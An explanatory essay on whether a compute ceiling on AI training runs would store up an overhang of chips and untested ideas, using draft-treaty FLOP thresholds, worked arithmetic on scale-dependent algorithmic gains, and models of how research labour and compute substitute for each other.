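# Would a compute ceiling on AI research store up a jump in capabilities?

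## What is a compute ceiling, and what is an overhang?

A compute ceiling is a limit, set by law or agreement, on how much computation any one AI experiment or training run may use. Several proposals for slowing AI rely on one, partly because computation is easier to measure than capability. The usual objection is that researchers would keep working below the limit, and chipmakers might keep making chips, so a good deal of capability could become available quickly once the limit is lifted. People in AI policy debates call this stored-up capability an overhang. The word's meaning has shifted since about 2010, and some of the disagreement comes from people using it in different senses.

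### Counting computation

Compute is the arithmetic used to train or run an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on its training data.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives typical regulatory figures for both: 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling on a run, and 10^20 FLOPS as a limit on the capacity of a cluster. A cluster running at that limit would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours. The paper also reports, citing the research group Epoch AI, that the computing power behind the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

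### A ceiling on paper

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed ceiling, in a draft treaty of November 2025. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, open their code and data to review, get written approval from inspectors and use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

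A lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, covers further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025 roughly 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those files, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

The table compares these thresholds with the training compute that Scher and colleagues report for three models: two from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one that OpenAI released openly. The third column assumes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are the largest cluster anyone could keep outside monitored sites under the draft. The last column assumes 100,000 H100s, the size of a very large data centre. Scher and colleagues calculated the 7.3 days and the two years, assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. The other times are scaled proportionally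 from these.

| Run | FLOP | On 16 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring starts | 10^22 | 7.3 days | under 2 minutes |
| Limit on further training of old models | 10^23 | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| Ban starts | 10^24 | 2 years | 3 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 years | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 years | 11 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 10 years | 14 hours |

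No developer spreads a single run over 100,000 chips that efficiently, so the last column is better read as a rate of work. At that rate, if the only rule were a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run, the owner of that data centre could complete about eight runs at the limit every day. A limit on chips, such as the production quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues list among their regulatory tools, instead restricts the total amount of computing, however the owners divide it up. The Scher draft mostly limits runs. It requires governments to locate and monitor chips and halts production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, but it leaves existing chips in place and puts no fixed cap on new ones.

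Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. They would rather limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they use FLOP as a proxy. They chose 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train the near-frontier models of August 2025. They expect training at that scale to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and they left some margin because algorithms improve. For the same reason, the treaty's technical body could revise the thresholds. Its director could make urgent changes, which would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's council approved them.

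### Why the same FLOP buys more each year

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a more capable model. It can come from a better network design, training procedure or choice of data. Its size is usually expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. In the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold gain on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

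If methods become three times as efficient each year, a 10^24 FLOP run two years after a treaty took effect would be worth 9 × 10^24 FLOP of the older methods, more than any model in the table used. A fixed ceiling therefore becomes less restrictive over time unless someone keeps lowering it or, as the Scher draft also proposes, restricts research into better methods. In a more extreme case from outside AI, LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* entry cites a 2010 report by US presidential advisers that computers solved a production-planning benchmark 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

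Before a large training run, developers usually train a series of small models, measure the error of each, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. In its simplest form, error = floor + a × C^(−b), where C is compute, the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and the fit supplies a and b. Suppose a lab finds that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the error above the floor. Then, without training anything larger than 10^24 FLOP, it can calculate that a 10^26 FLOP run would leave 64% of the above-floor error at 10^24 FLOP. The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest run measured. It also predicts only error on the training task, not which practical skills a model with that error would have.

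The compute-equivalent gain from a method may also depend on the size of the training run. Suppose a new optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts the parameters, lets a run of 10^22 FLOP match what used to take 3 × 10^22. If it also lets a run of 10^25 FLOP match what used to take 3 × 10^25, the improvement is scale-invariant, and the lab could have learned its full value from the small experiment. If the gain changes with the size of the run, the improvement is scale-dependent. A threefold gain at 10^22 FLOP might disappear by 10^25, so a lab limited to small runs would overrate the method. Another method might look useless at 10^22 FLOP and help only at 10^25, so the same lab would discard it. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, mentions the possibility of gains that appear only in larger runs in a footnote, but gives no evidence for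 it.

### How "overhang" changed its meaning

Early uses of "overhang" had nothing to do with treaties. In the conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would follow if software, not hardware, were holding back human-level AI. Sandberg (2010) explains the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest computer its makers can afford. Little capacity will be left for extra copies, and what follows can go no faster than the supply of new machines. If software is the bottleneck, chips will keep getting cheaper while researchers are stuck, and by the time someone finds the missing idea, the world will have far more hardware than one such system needs. Its owners could then run many copies at once, or very fast ones. In 2010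 Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that a late software breakthrough would be more abrupt. He suggested deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip capacity, as a precaution against an overhang, though he doubted that anyone would want to do it.

The phrase spread quickly, and by May 2011 a blogger was quoting a warning about a "massive hardware overhang" in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) preferred "computing overhang" and warned that AIs copied across existing machines could soon outnumber people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience and added a second untapped resource, the text already online, which a machine that reads fast enough could absorb in a short time. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term much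 as Sandberg did, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software for them arrives.

An early objection to the idea of an overhang appears in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion. One participant asked why the resources that make up an overhang would still be unused. If hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will already be using a lot of it, and a machine that reads quickly will have read most of the internet on its way to becoming intelligent. This is a good objection to an overhang that is supposed to build up by accident, but it is much weaker against an overhang under a ceiling, because the law would stop developers from using up the resource.

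By 2023, people were using the term "overhang" in arguments about whether to slow down AI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023), writing as head of OpenAI, thought it safer for artificial general intelligence to come soon, in part because there would be "less of a compute overhang" and the later stages would probably go more slowly. This is Sandberg's 2010 argument, with an added preference for AGI coming soon. As calls for a pause on large training runs spread that year, the term came to refer to compute for training AI rather than running it. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts defined an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wished and the rules let them, above all by using more training compute. An overhang defined this way can be measured in orders of magnitude of FLOP.

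The shift makes sense given how views of hardware had changed. Sandberg reviewed the record to 2010 and found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI in many fields. Fifteen years later, Scher and colleagues wrote that recent advances had come mainly from using more compute in training. If that is right, spare chips can produce a more capable model as well as more copies of the same one. The older sense of "overhang" is still in use, though. A commenter under the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run, and thought this mismatch was most of what people meant by the word.

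### Chips and ideas

Two things can build up under a compute ceiling, and the literature often conflates them. One is a hardware overhang, meaning chips and data centres that exist but that nobody is allowed to use for large training runs. The other is a backlog of ideas and scaling laws that researchers have tested only below the ceiling.

The gains from extra chips and better algorithms multiply. Suppose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is lifted after three years, when the leading lab has enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The chips allow a run 100 times larger. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year under the ceiling, and all of that gain carried over to the larger run, the new methods would add a factor of 27, making the lab's first large run equivalent to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods. If only a ninefold gain carried over, the figure would be 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips contribute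 more than the algorithms in both cases, but a longer ceiling or a smaller stock of chips would make the algorithms matter relatively more.

They also need different remedies. Production quotas or the destruction of existing chips would shrink only the hardware overhang, and limits on research would shrink only the backlog of ideas. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then be able to move quickly, whereas without chips and the factories that make them it might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure.

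Neither store matters while a ceiling holds. According to AI Impacts, a jump requires that the ceiling end suddenly or that someone evade it, and that developers then achieve catch-up growth, meaning faster than normal progress back towards the level expected without the pause. They think the claim that slowing AI generally creates an overhang is far too strong, since raising the price of compute, for instance, creates none, but they treat a cap on training compute as the central case where one might arise. The worry is that small experiments below a ceiling would build up a backlog of ideas untried at scale and extrapolated scaling laws, which developers could then apply all at once to a much larger run. The main reply is that ideas proven only at small scale seldom work unchanged at large scale, so the backlog is smaller, and slower to use, than it looks.

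## How could ideas tested cheaply turn into a sudden jump?

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post that finds no such examples, illustrates the fear of a hardware-driven jump with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. After the ban, developers use the improved chips to return to the old trend very quickly or all at once. Under a compute ceiling, a backlog of ideas could add to that jump.

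The argument is strongest when each premise claims no more than it has to:

1. Research goes on below the ceiling. It can be slower than before, so long as some useful ideas turn up.
2. What researchers learn lasts and spreads, so that whoever trains the first large model can use it.
3. Some of it applies above the ceiling. A few improvements that keep working would do, or a scaling law accurate enough to plan a large run.
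4. Chips for a large run exist, or a developer can get them quickly.
5. The limit ends abruptly, through repeal, expiry or evasion.

If all five premises hold, progress that would otherwise have taken years arrives in the months it takes to train the first large models. The premises don't determine how big the jump would be or how much of it would come from the ideas, but some arithmetic helps estimate both.

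### A worked example

Effective compute is the compute a run uses multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of its methods. People usually quote that gain as a single number. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, multiplies FLOP by one software-efficiency figure regardless of the size of the run, and lists this as a limitation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the gain as a function of compute, as the example does.

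Suppose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, stands for four years, and the largest runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives fivefold as the top of its range for annual growth since 2010. Four years at that pace is a factor of 5^4 = 625, so the first unrestricted run would use 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP if it returned to that trend. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assumed for their treaty, 100,000 H100s would finish it in about 73 days.

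Meanwhile researchers have found eleven ideas. Ten are scale-invariant, and each lets a lab do with one FLOP what used to take 1.3. Together they are worth 1.3^10, or about 14, if the gains multiply cleanly. (They may not. When Gundlach and colleagues put a set of improvements into one model, they measured a gain of 7.9, where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7.)

The eleventh idea is scale-dependent. It gives no improvement at 10^24 FLOP (a gain of 1x), and its gain doubles with each tenfold rise in compute after that. With 625 times as much compute, or 2.8 tenfold rises, the gain is 2^2.8, or about 7x. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls such ideas compute-dependent, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 in that class.

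| | Last run under the ceiling | First run after it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual compute (FLOP) | 10^24 | 6.25 × 10^26 | 625 |
| Gain from the ten scale-invariant ideas | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Gain from the scale-dependent idea | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^28 | 4,300 |

The ten small ideas add nothing to the jump, even though they are most of what the researchers achieved, because the lab was already using them in its last capped run. Over the four years under the ceiling, models visibly improved as if compute had nearly doubled each year. Most of the jump, 77% on a logarithmic scale, comes from the larger size of the new run. The rest comes from gains that could not show under the ceiling.

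How much progress a compute ceiling could hide depends on how algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (T) combine to produce capability. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas. In the usual one, capability = A × T, so every improvement in algorithms raises capability immediately at any scale. In the other, which they offer as an extreme case, capability = min(A, T) × T. If T is stuck at a ceiling, research that pushes A past T leaves capability at T². If T then rises 625-fold and A is already high enough, capability rises by a factor of 625², or about 390,000. Under the first formula, the same increase in T would raise capability only 625-fold. An idea whose gain doubles with each tenfold rise in compute is much closer to the first formula than to the second.

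Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt that anyone would find many such ideas under a ceiling. Researchers short of compute have no incentive to look for methods that help only in runs they cannot do, and no way to validate the ones they find. They would more likely improve small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This argument is most convincing if everyone expects the ceiling to last. A lab that knew the ceiling would end on a fixed date would have some reason to prepare designs for afterward, though it still could not test them before then.

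### Gains used below the ceiling

Scale-invariant ideas, which help equally at any scale, cause problems sooner because they let developers train more capable models under a fixed ceiling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3x to 60x a year, while Scher and colleagues use 3x, so regulators might have to lower the ceiling quickly.

Lowering the ceiling would make the eventual jump larger. To hold effective compute at 10^24 FLOP despite the ten small ideas, regulators would have to cut the ceiling to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP by the end of the fourth year. Capped models would then stop improving, but the first unrestricted run would be a step of about 60,000-fold instead of 4,300-fold, because the 14-fold gain, which labs would otherwise already have been using, would arrive along with everything else. Restricting research as well, which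 Barnett also expects to be necessary for any restraint longer than a few months, avoids this increase. If no new ideas turn up at all, the step is 625-fold.

The small ideas don't change the size of the step, but they raise the level at which it ends. Without the ten ideas in the example, and with everything else the same, the first unrestricted run reaches 4.3 × 10^27 effective FLOP. With them, it reaches 6 × 10^28. If some dangerous skill appeared at 10^28, only the run with the ten ideas would cross that threshold, and it would do so within a single step. AI Impacts considers the location of the step as important as its size, because it thinks time is most valuable near the most dangerous capability levels, when models are more useful for safety research and people have a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. So someone worried about the backlog can accept that most of it gets used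 as it accumulates and still want it to be smaller.

### Against a world without a ceiling

The table below compares the two paths, assuming that the ten small ideas arrive at an even rate and that researchers know the eleventh from the start.

| Year | Effective FLOP with the ceiling | Effective FLOP without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
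| 2 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| 4, before the limit ends | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^28 |
| 4, first unrestricted run | 6 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^28 |

Without a ceiling, effective compute grows nearly 16-fold a year. Under the ceiling, developers make about one year's worth of that progress in four years. The first large run then adds the other three years' worth, bringing effective compute to the same level as without a ceiling.

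The two worlds end up level only because the example gives them the same ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute. If so, a ceiling would slow the ideas too. If the capped world found only five of the ten small ideas, its first large run would reach about a quarter of the unrestricted level. A lab barred from large runs might instead move its people onto algorithms and find more ideas. AI Impacts thought this unlikely, arguing that research staff do not switch so easily between the two kinds of work, and that a lab able to make much faster algorithmic progress would already be making it.

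*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a single capability scale to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and found that capability rises by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, the 4,300-fold increase would raise capability by 1.4 units. That is about a third more than the gap between GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, which scores 2.65. The frontier has been advancing by 0.55 units a year, so 1.4 units is roughly two and a half years of progress. The 0.39 figure is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the estimates differ between families. Using the lowest and highest gives a gain of 1.0 to 1.7 units.

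*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the move from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times more compute and about 80 times better algorithms. Together, these increased effective compute by nearly six factors of ten, compared with 3.6 for the step in the example.

Ho and colleagues' figures also suggest that the example understates progress under a ceiling. They estimate that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, whereas the ten small ideas add 0.11. If 0.3 is right, a capped lab progresses at more than half the frontier's rate and trails by about 1.0 unit after four years, so the jump is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But they measured progress while training runs were growing, and they lacked the data to test whether gains depend on scale, so they assumed that they do not. If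 labs made some of those gains only because their runs were growing, a capped lab would progress more slowly than 0.3 units a year and the jump would be larger.

### Where the argument could fail

Research below the ceiling would build up few useful ideas if most of them needed larger runs, or if inspectors could police small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that half of them would still have been possible under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training run, about 500 times lower than the ceiling in the example. On that evidence, the premise that small runs can produce many useful ideas looks fairly safe. It would be weaker if the innovations ruled out by the cap mattered much more than those it allowed, which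 a count of innovations cannot show.

The claim that results last and spread is the hardest to dispute, at least for ideas that researchers write down. Barnett's 2026 paper classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A better algorithm also helps every chip already installed, as *GATE* assumes, whereas a better chip design helps only people who buy new chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, and the one that is behind gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That figure follows from the scenario's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. The claim would fail if large training runs depended on know-how that only practising teams hold and that they lose when they stop.

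If gains measured in small experiments shrink as runs grow, the backlog would make the jump smaller. Suppose the ten small ideas were worth a factor of 14 at 10^24 FLOP and nothing at 6 × 10^26. The lab would lose that advantage as it scaled up, and the step would fall from a factor of 4,300 to about 310. Researchers could check whether the gains hold by testing the same methods at several run sizes.

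In the example, a single very large data centre could do the first unrestricted run in a few months, so chips are not the obstacle. For a ceiling set close to the frontier, the growth of the world's chip stock during the pause matters more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that construction delays will slow the growth of labs' total compute, but allows that training runs might still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave training a larger share. A cap on chips would limit the growth of the stock, and so might a fall in orders if buyers could not use the chips for their most valuable purpose. If the stock barely grew, the first run after the ceiling would be little larger than the last one under it, and most of the jump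 would disappear.

Having enough chips also doesn't mean a developer can use them well. AI Impacts expects a 10^28 FLOP run to go better for a lab that did a 10^27 run the year before. A developer that jumped straight to a run 625 times its previous largest would skip nearly three of these tenfold steps, and the arithmetic above doesn't account for that.

Whether the limit would end abruptly depends more on politics than on machine learning. AI Impacts list several ways it could happen: a law expires without renewal, a court strikes it down, or a rival's advance frightens a government into repeal. They call a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. Developers could also evade the limit while it is still in force, and this gets easier as the chip stock grows. In Gan's scenario, where installed compute doubles every six months, a rival that starts six months behind a paused leader needs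 12 months to reach the leader's level if it breaks the agreement on the first day. If it waits two years, it needs under six months to close the same capability gap. With a planned exit, the limit would not end abruptly. If the ceiling in the example rose fivefold each year after the fourth year, effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year, as fast as in the world without a ceiling, and the capped world would stay about three years behind.

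## How much AI research could continue below a ceiling?

Barnett's list of 36 past innovations suggests that researchers under a ceiling would keep finding useful ideas with small runs. But some economists who study AI think labs are short of experiments rather than ideas, so a rule that restricts experiments would slow research as well as training. How much research could continue depends largely on whether the rule limits the size of each experiment or the total amount of experimenting. Since 2026 it has also depended on how much of the work AI agents can do.

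### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett chose his two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had published detailed accounts of how they trained them. He listed the innovations that went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for those two models and three earlier ones that they build on. He included an innovation only if the developers had used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. The list includes the transformer, a common optimiser, two studies of scaling laws, and a good deal of engineering for splitting a model across chips.

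He then went back to the paper that introduced each innovation, worked out the compute behind every model in it, and added up the figures. For some papers he got figures from the authors. The total for the 2017 transformer paper is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including test runs with parts of the design removed, all on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount of compute. Eight of those nine produce mathematically identical results faster or with less memory, so a few training steps on enough chips will show whether they work, without training a whole model.

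His appendix gives a figure for each innovation, so readers can count how many fit under a given cap. The table compares those counts with the thresholds in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Cap on a paper's total compute | Innovations that fit | Same figure in the draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 | no threshold |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 | monitoring starts |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 | limit on further training of old models |
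| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 | ban starts |

The entry that used the most compute is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead instead of one. The research for its paper used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

These counts probably understate what a compute ceiling would allow, because Barnett was modelling a stricter rule, a cap on a researcher or company's total compute in some period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. A paper's total usually covers many runs, so some of the twelve papers above 10^22 FLOP may not include any run that large. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run, with no other rule, would have allowed all the research in the 36 papers.

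A cap on hardware would have had a different effect. Barnett estimates that limiting researchers to eight H100 chips would also have ruled out about half the innovations. The draft treaty's limit for unmonitored sites is twice that, and 16 of the 23 innovations for which he found hardware figures used no more than roughly 16 H100s' worth of computing power. The other seven are all techniques for spreading a model over many chips, which very large runs require. Four of the seven used negligible FLOP, so a ceiling on FLOP per run would let a company with a big data centre keep perfecting the engineering for large runs, as long as it stopped each test after a few steps.

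Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett finds that the FLOP behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Falling prices can't explain all of that growth, since FLOP per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend holds, the median innovation will need 10^24 FLOP in 2028. In the appendix, seven of the eight innovations dated 2024 used more than 10^22 FLOP, against five of the 28 earlier ones. The overall count, in which 24 of 36 innovations used no more than 10^22 FLOP, therefore overstates how much research could continue under a tight cap, because many of the low-compute innovations are old.

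Still, researchers may have used more compute because they had more. Total compute rises with cluster size in Barnett's data, and he expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier. Like Cunningham and colleagues, he also thinks researchers might turn to innovations that mainly help smaller models, which would add less to a later jump.

Barnett's estimates leave out two large uses of compute. One is failed experiments, and there may be many of these for every published success. The other is testing innovations at scale. Barnett counts the first paper on an innovation, but developers often use much more compute to confirm that it still works in a bigger model, and a ceiling would block the largest of those tests. In one example from his list, the original paper on fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text,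 used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation used another 8.6 × 10^22.

The sample covers only pretraining in open models, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which labs now use heavily to teach models to reason. It may also be skewed because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself.

Research on very small models also suggests that progress doesn't need frontier-sized runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Every run that matches GPT-2 uses hundreds of times less compute than 10^24 FLOP. But some of the methods behind that gain probably came from people working on much larger models, and a ceiling would cut off that source.

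### If experiments are the bottleneck

Only a small part of a lab's research computing goes into the models it releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments the other 90%. "Experiments" here means any training that did not directly shape a released model, so some may have been very large.

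Whitfill and colleagues treat this experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. They want to forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is the compute used for the training run and E is the compute spent on experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, more experiments speed up progress, but each percentage gain in A gets harder to find as A rises, because β is positive.

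If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI. At that ratio, a lab that tripled its experimental compute each year would improve its algorithms about 2.8-fold (3^0.95) a year. If E stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Because time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon.

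The paper considers labs that run short of money or chips, where training and experiments slow down together. Under OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending, for example, the paper's model delays the date at which AI agents can succeed at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033.

A compute ceiling would freeze C but let E keep growing with the lab's stock of chips. In their equations, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of C plus 0.95 times the growth of E. If C and E had been growing equally fast, freezing C would leave 0.95/1.95, or about 49%, of the time horizon's growth. The previous section's estimate from Ho and colleagues' data, which uses a different method, also put a capped lab at roughly half the usual pace.

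In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation, giving them two-thirds of the weight and assuming headcount grows 1.6-fold a year. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI chips, freezing C in this version leaves about 36% of normal growth. A lab could also shift the compute saved on final runs to experiments, but if those runs had used only 10% of its compute, E would rise only once, by about 11%.

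Both percentages assume that researchers learn as much about algorithms from an experiment below the ceiling as from a bigger one, and that the lab keeps buying chips. If the chip stock were also frozen, E would stop growing and, in the model, progress would gradually slow to a stop.

The paper tests part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay nearly the same while the compute varies, so if the relationship in the first equation is a power law, a plot of log time horizon against log compute should be a straight line. Most of the time horizons are estimates from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for Meta having trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text.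 A curve that flattens at the top fitted slightly better still, which would mean that each further gain takes more compute.

This supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it doesn't test the second, which contains the claim that experiments drive algorithmic progress. The paper says its results would not distinguish its model from others that imply the same straight line.

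### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

The debate over whether labour can replace compute grew out of a different worry, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The question also matters under a compute ceiling, because researchers who can't run a large experiment might get some of the same information by thinking harder about small ones.

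Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sets out the formula that economists normally use for this, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight α is 0.5 throughout, and today's values of K, L and Y are all 1. The parameter ρ describes how easily labour replaces compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace of progress has a limit, however much labour is added.

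Suppose ρ is −0.4 and a lab gets a thousand times as much research labour with no extra compute. Then L^ρ is 1000^(−0.4), or 0.063. Averaging that with the compute term, which stays at 1, gives 0.53. Raising 0.53 to the power −2.5 gives 4.9, so progress is about five times faster. The table gives the pace for other cases.

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
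| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The choice of ρ matters little if labour increases tenfold, but enormously if it increases a millionfold. Researchers are therefore unlikely to determine the right value of ρ by observing today's labs, where the increase is still modest.

Epoch AI argued for a ρ of around −0.4, the value one study found for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that economists estimated ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and nobody knows whether the formula holds over a millionfold range. Another is that those estimates count extra workers but not smarter ones. Forethought also doubts the implied top speeds, because it finds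 it hard to believe that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers, who could design much better experiments and stop bad ones early, would speed up software progress less than tenfold.

That last point is a judgement, and a sceptic could accept the low top speed. Forethought calls the note rough and estimates a 10 to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

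Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. Sceptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better algorithms don't make room for more of those. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Labs were also hiring quickly in those years, so additional researchers may have made up for some of the missing large experiments, though the record doesn't show how far that could go.

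Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how far each lab shifted from staff towards compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1 they are complements and compute can become a hard bottleneck.

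If all research compute counts equally, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which means researchers can easily substitute for compute. If only the number of near-frontier experiments counts, the estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

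The two results differ so much because compute got cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment still rose faster than wages.

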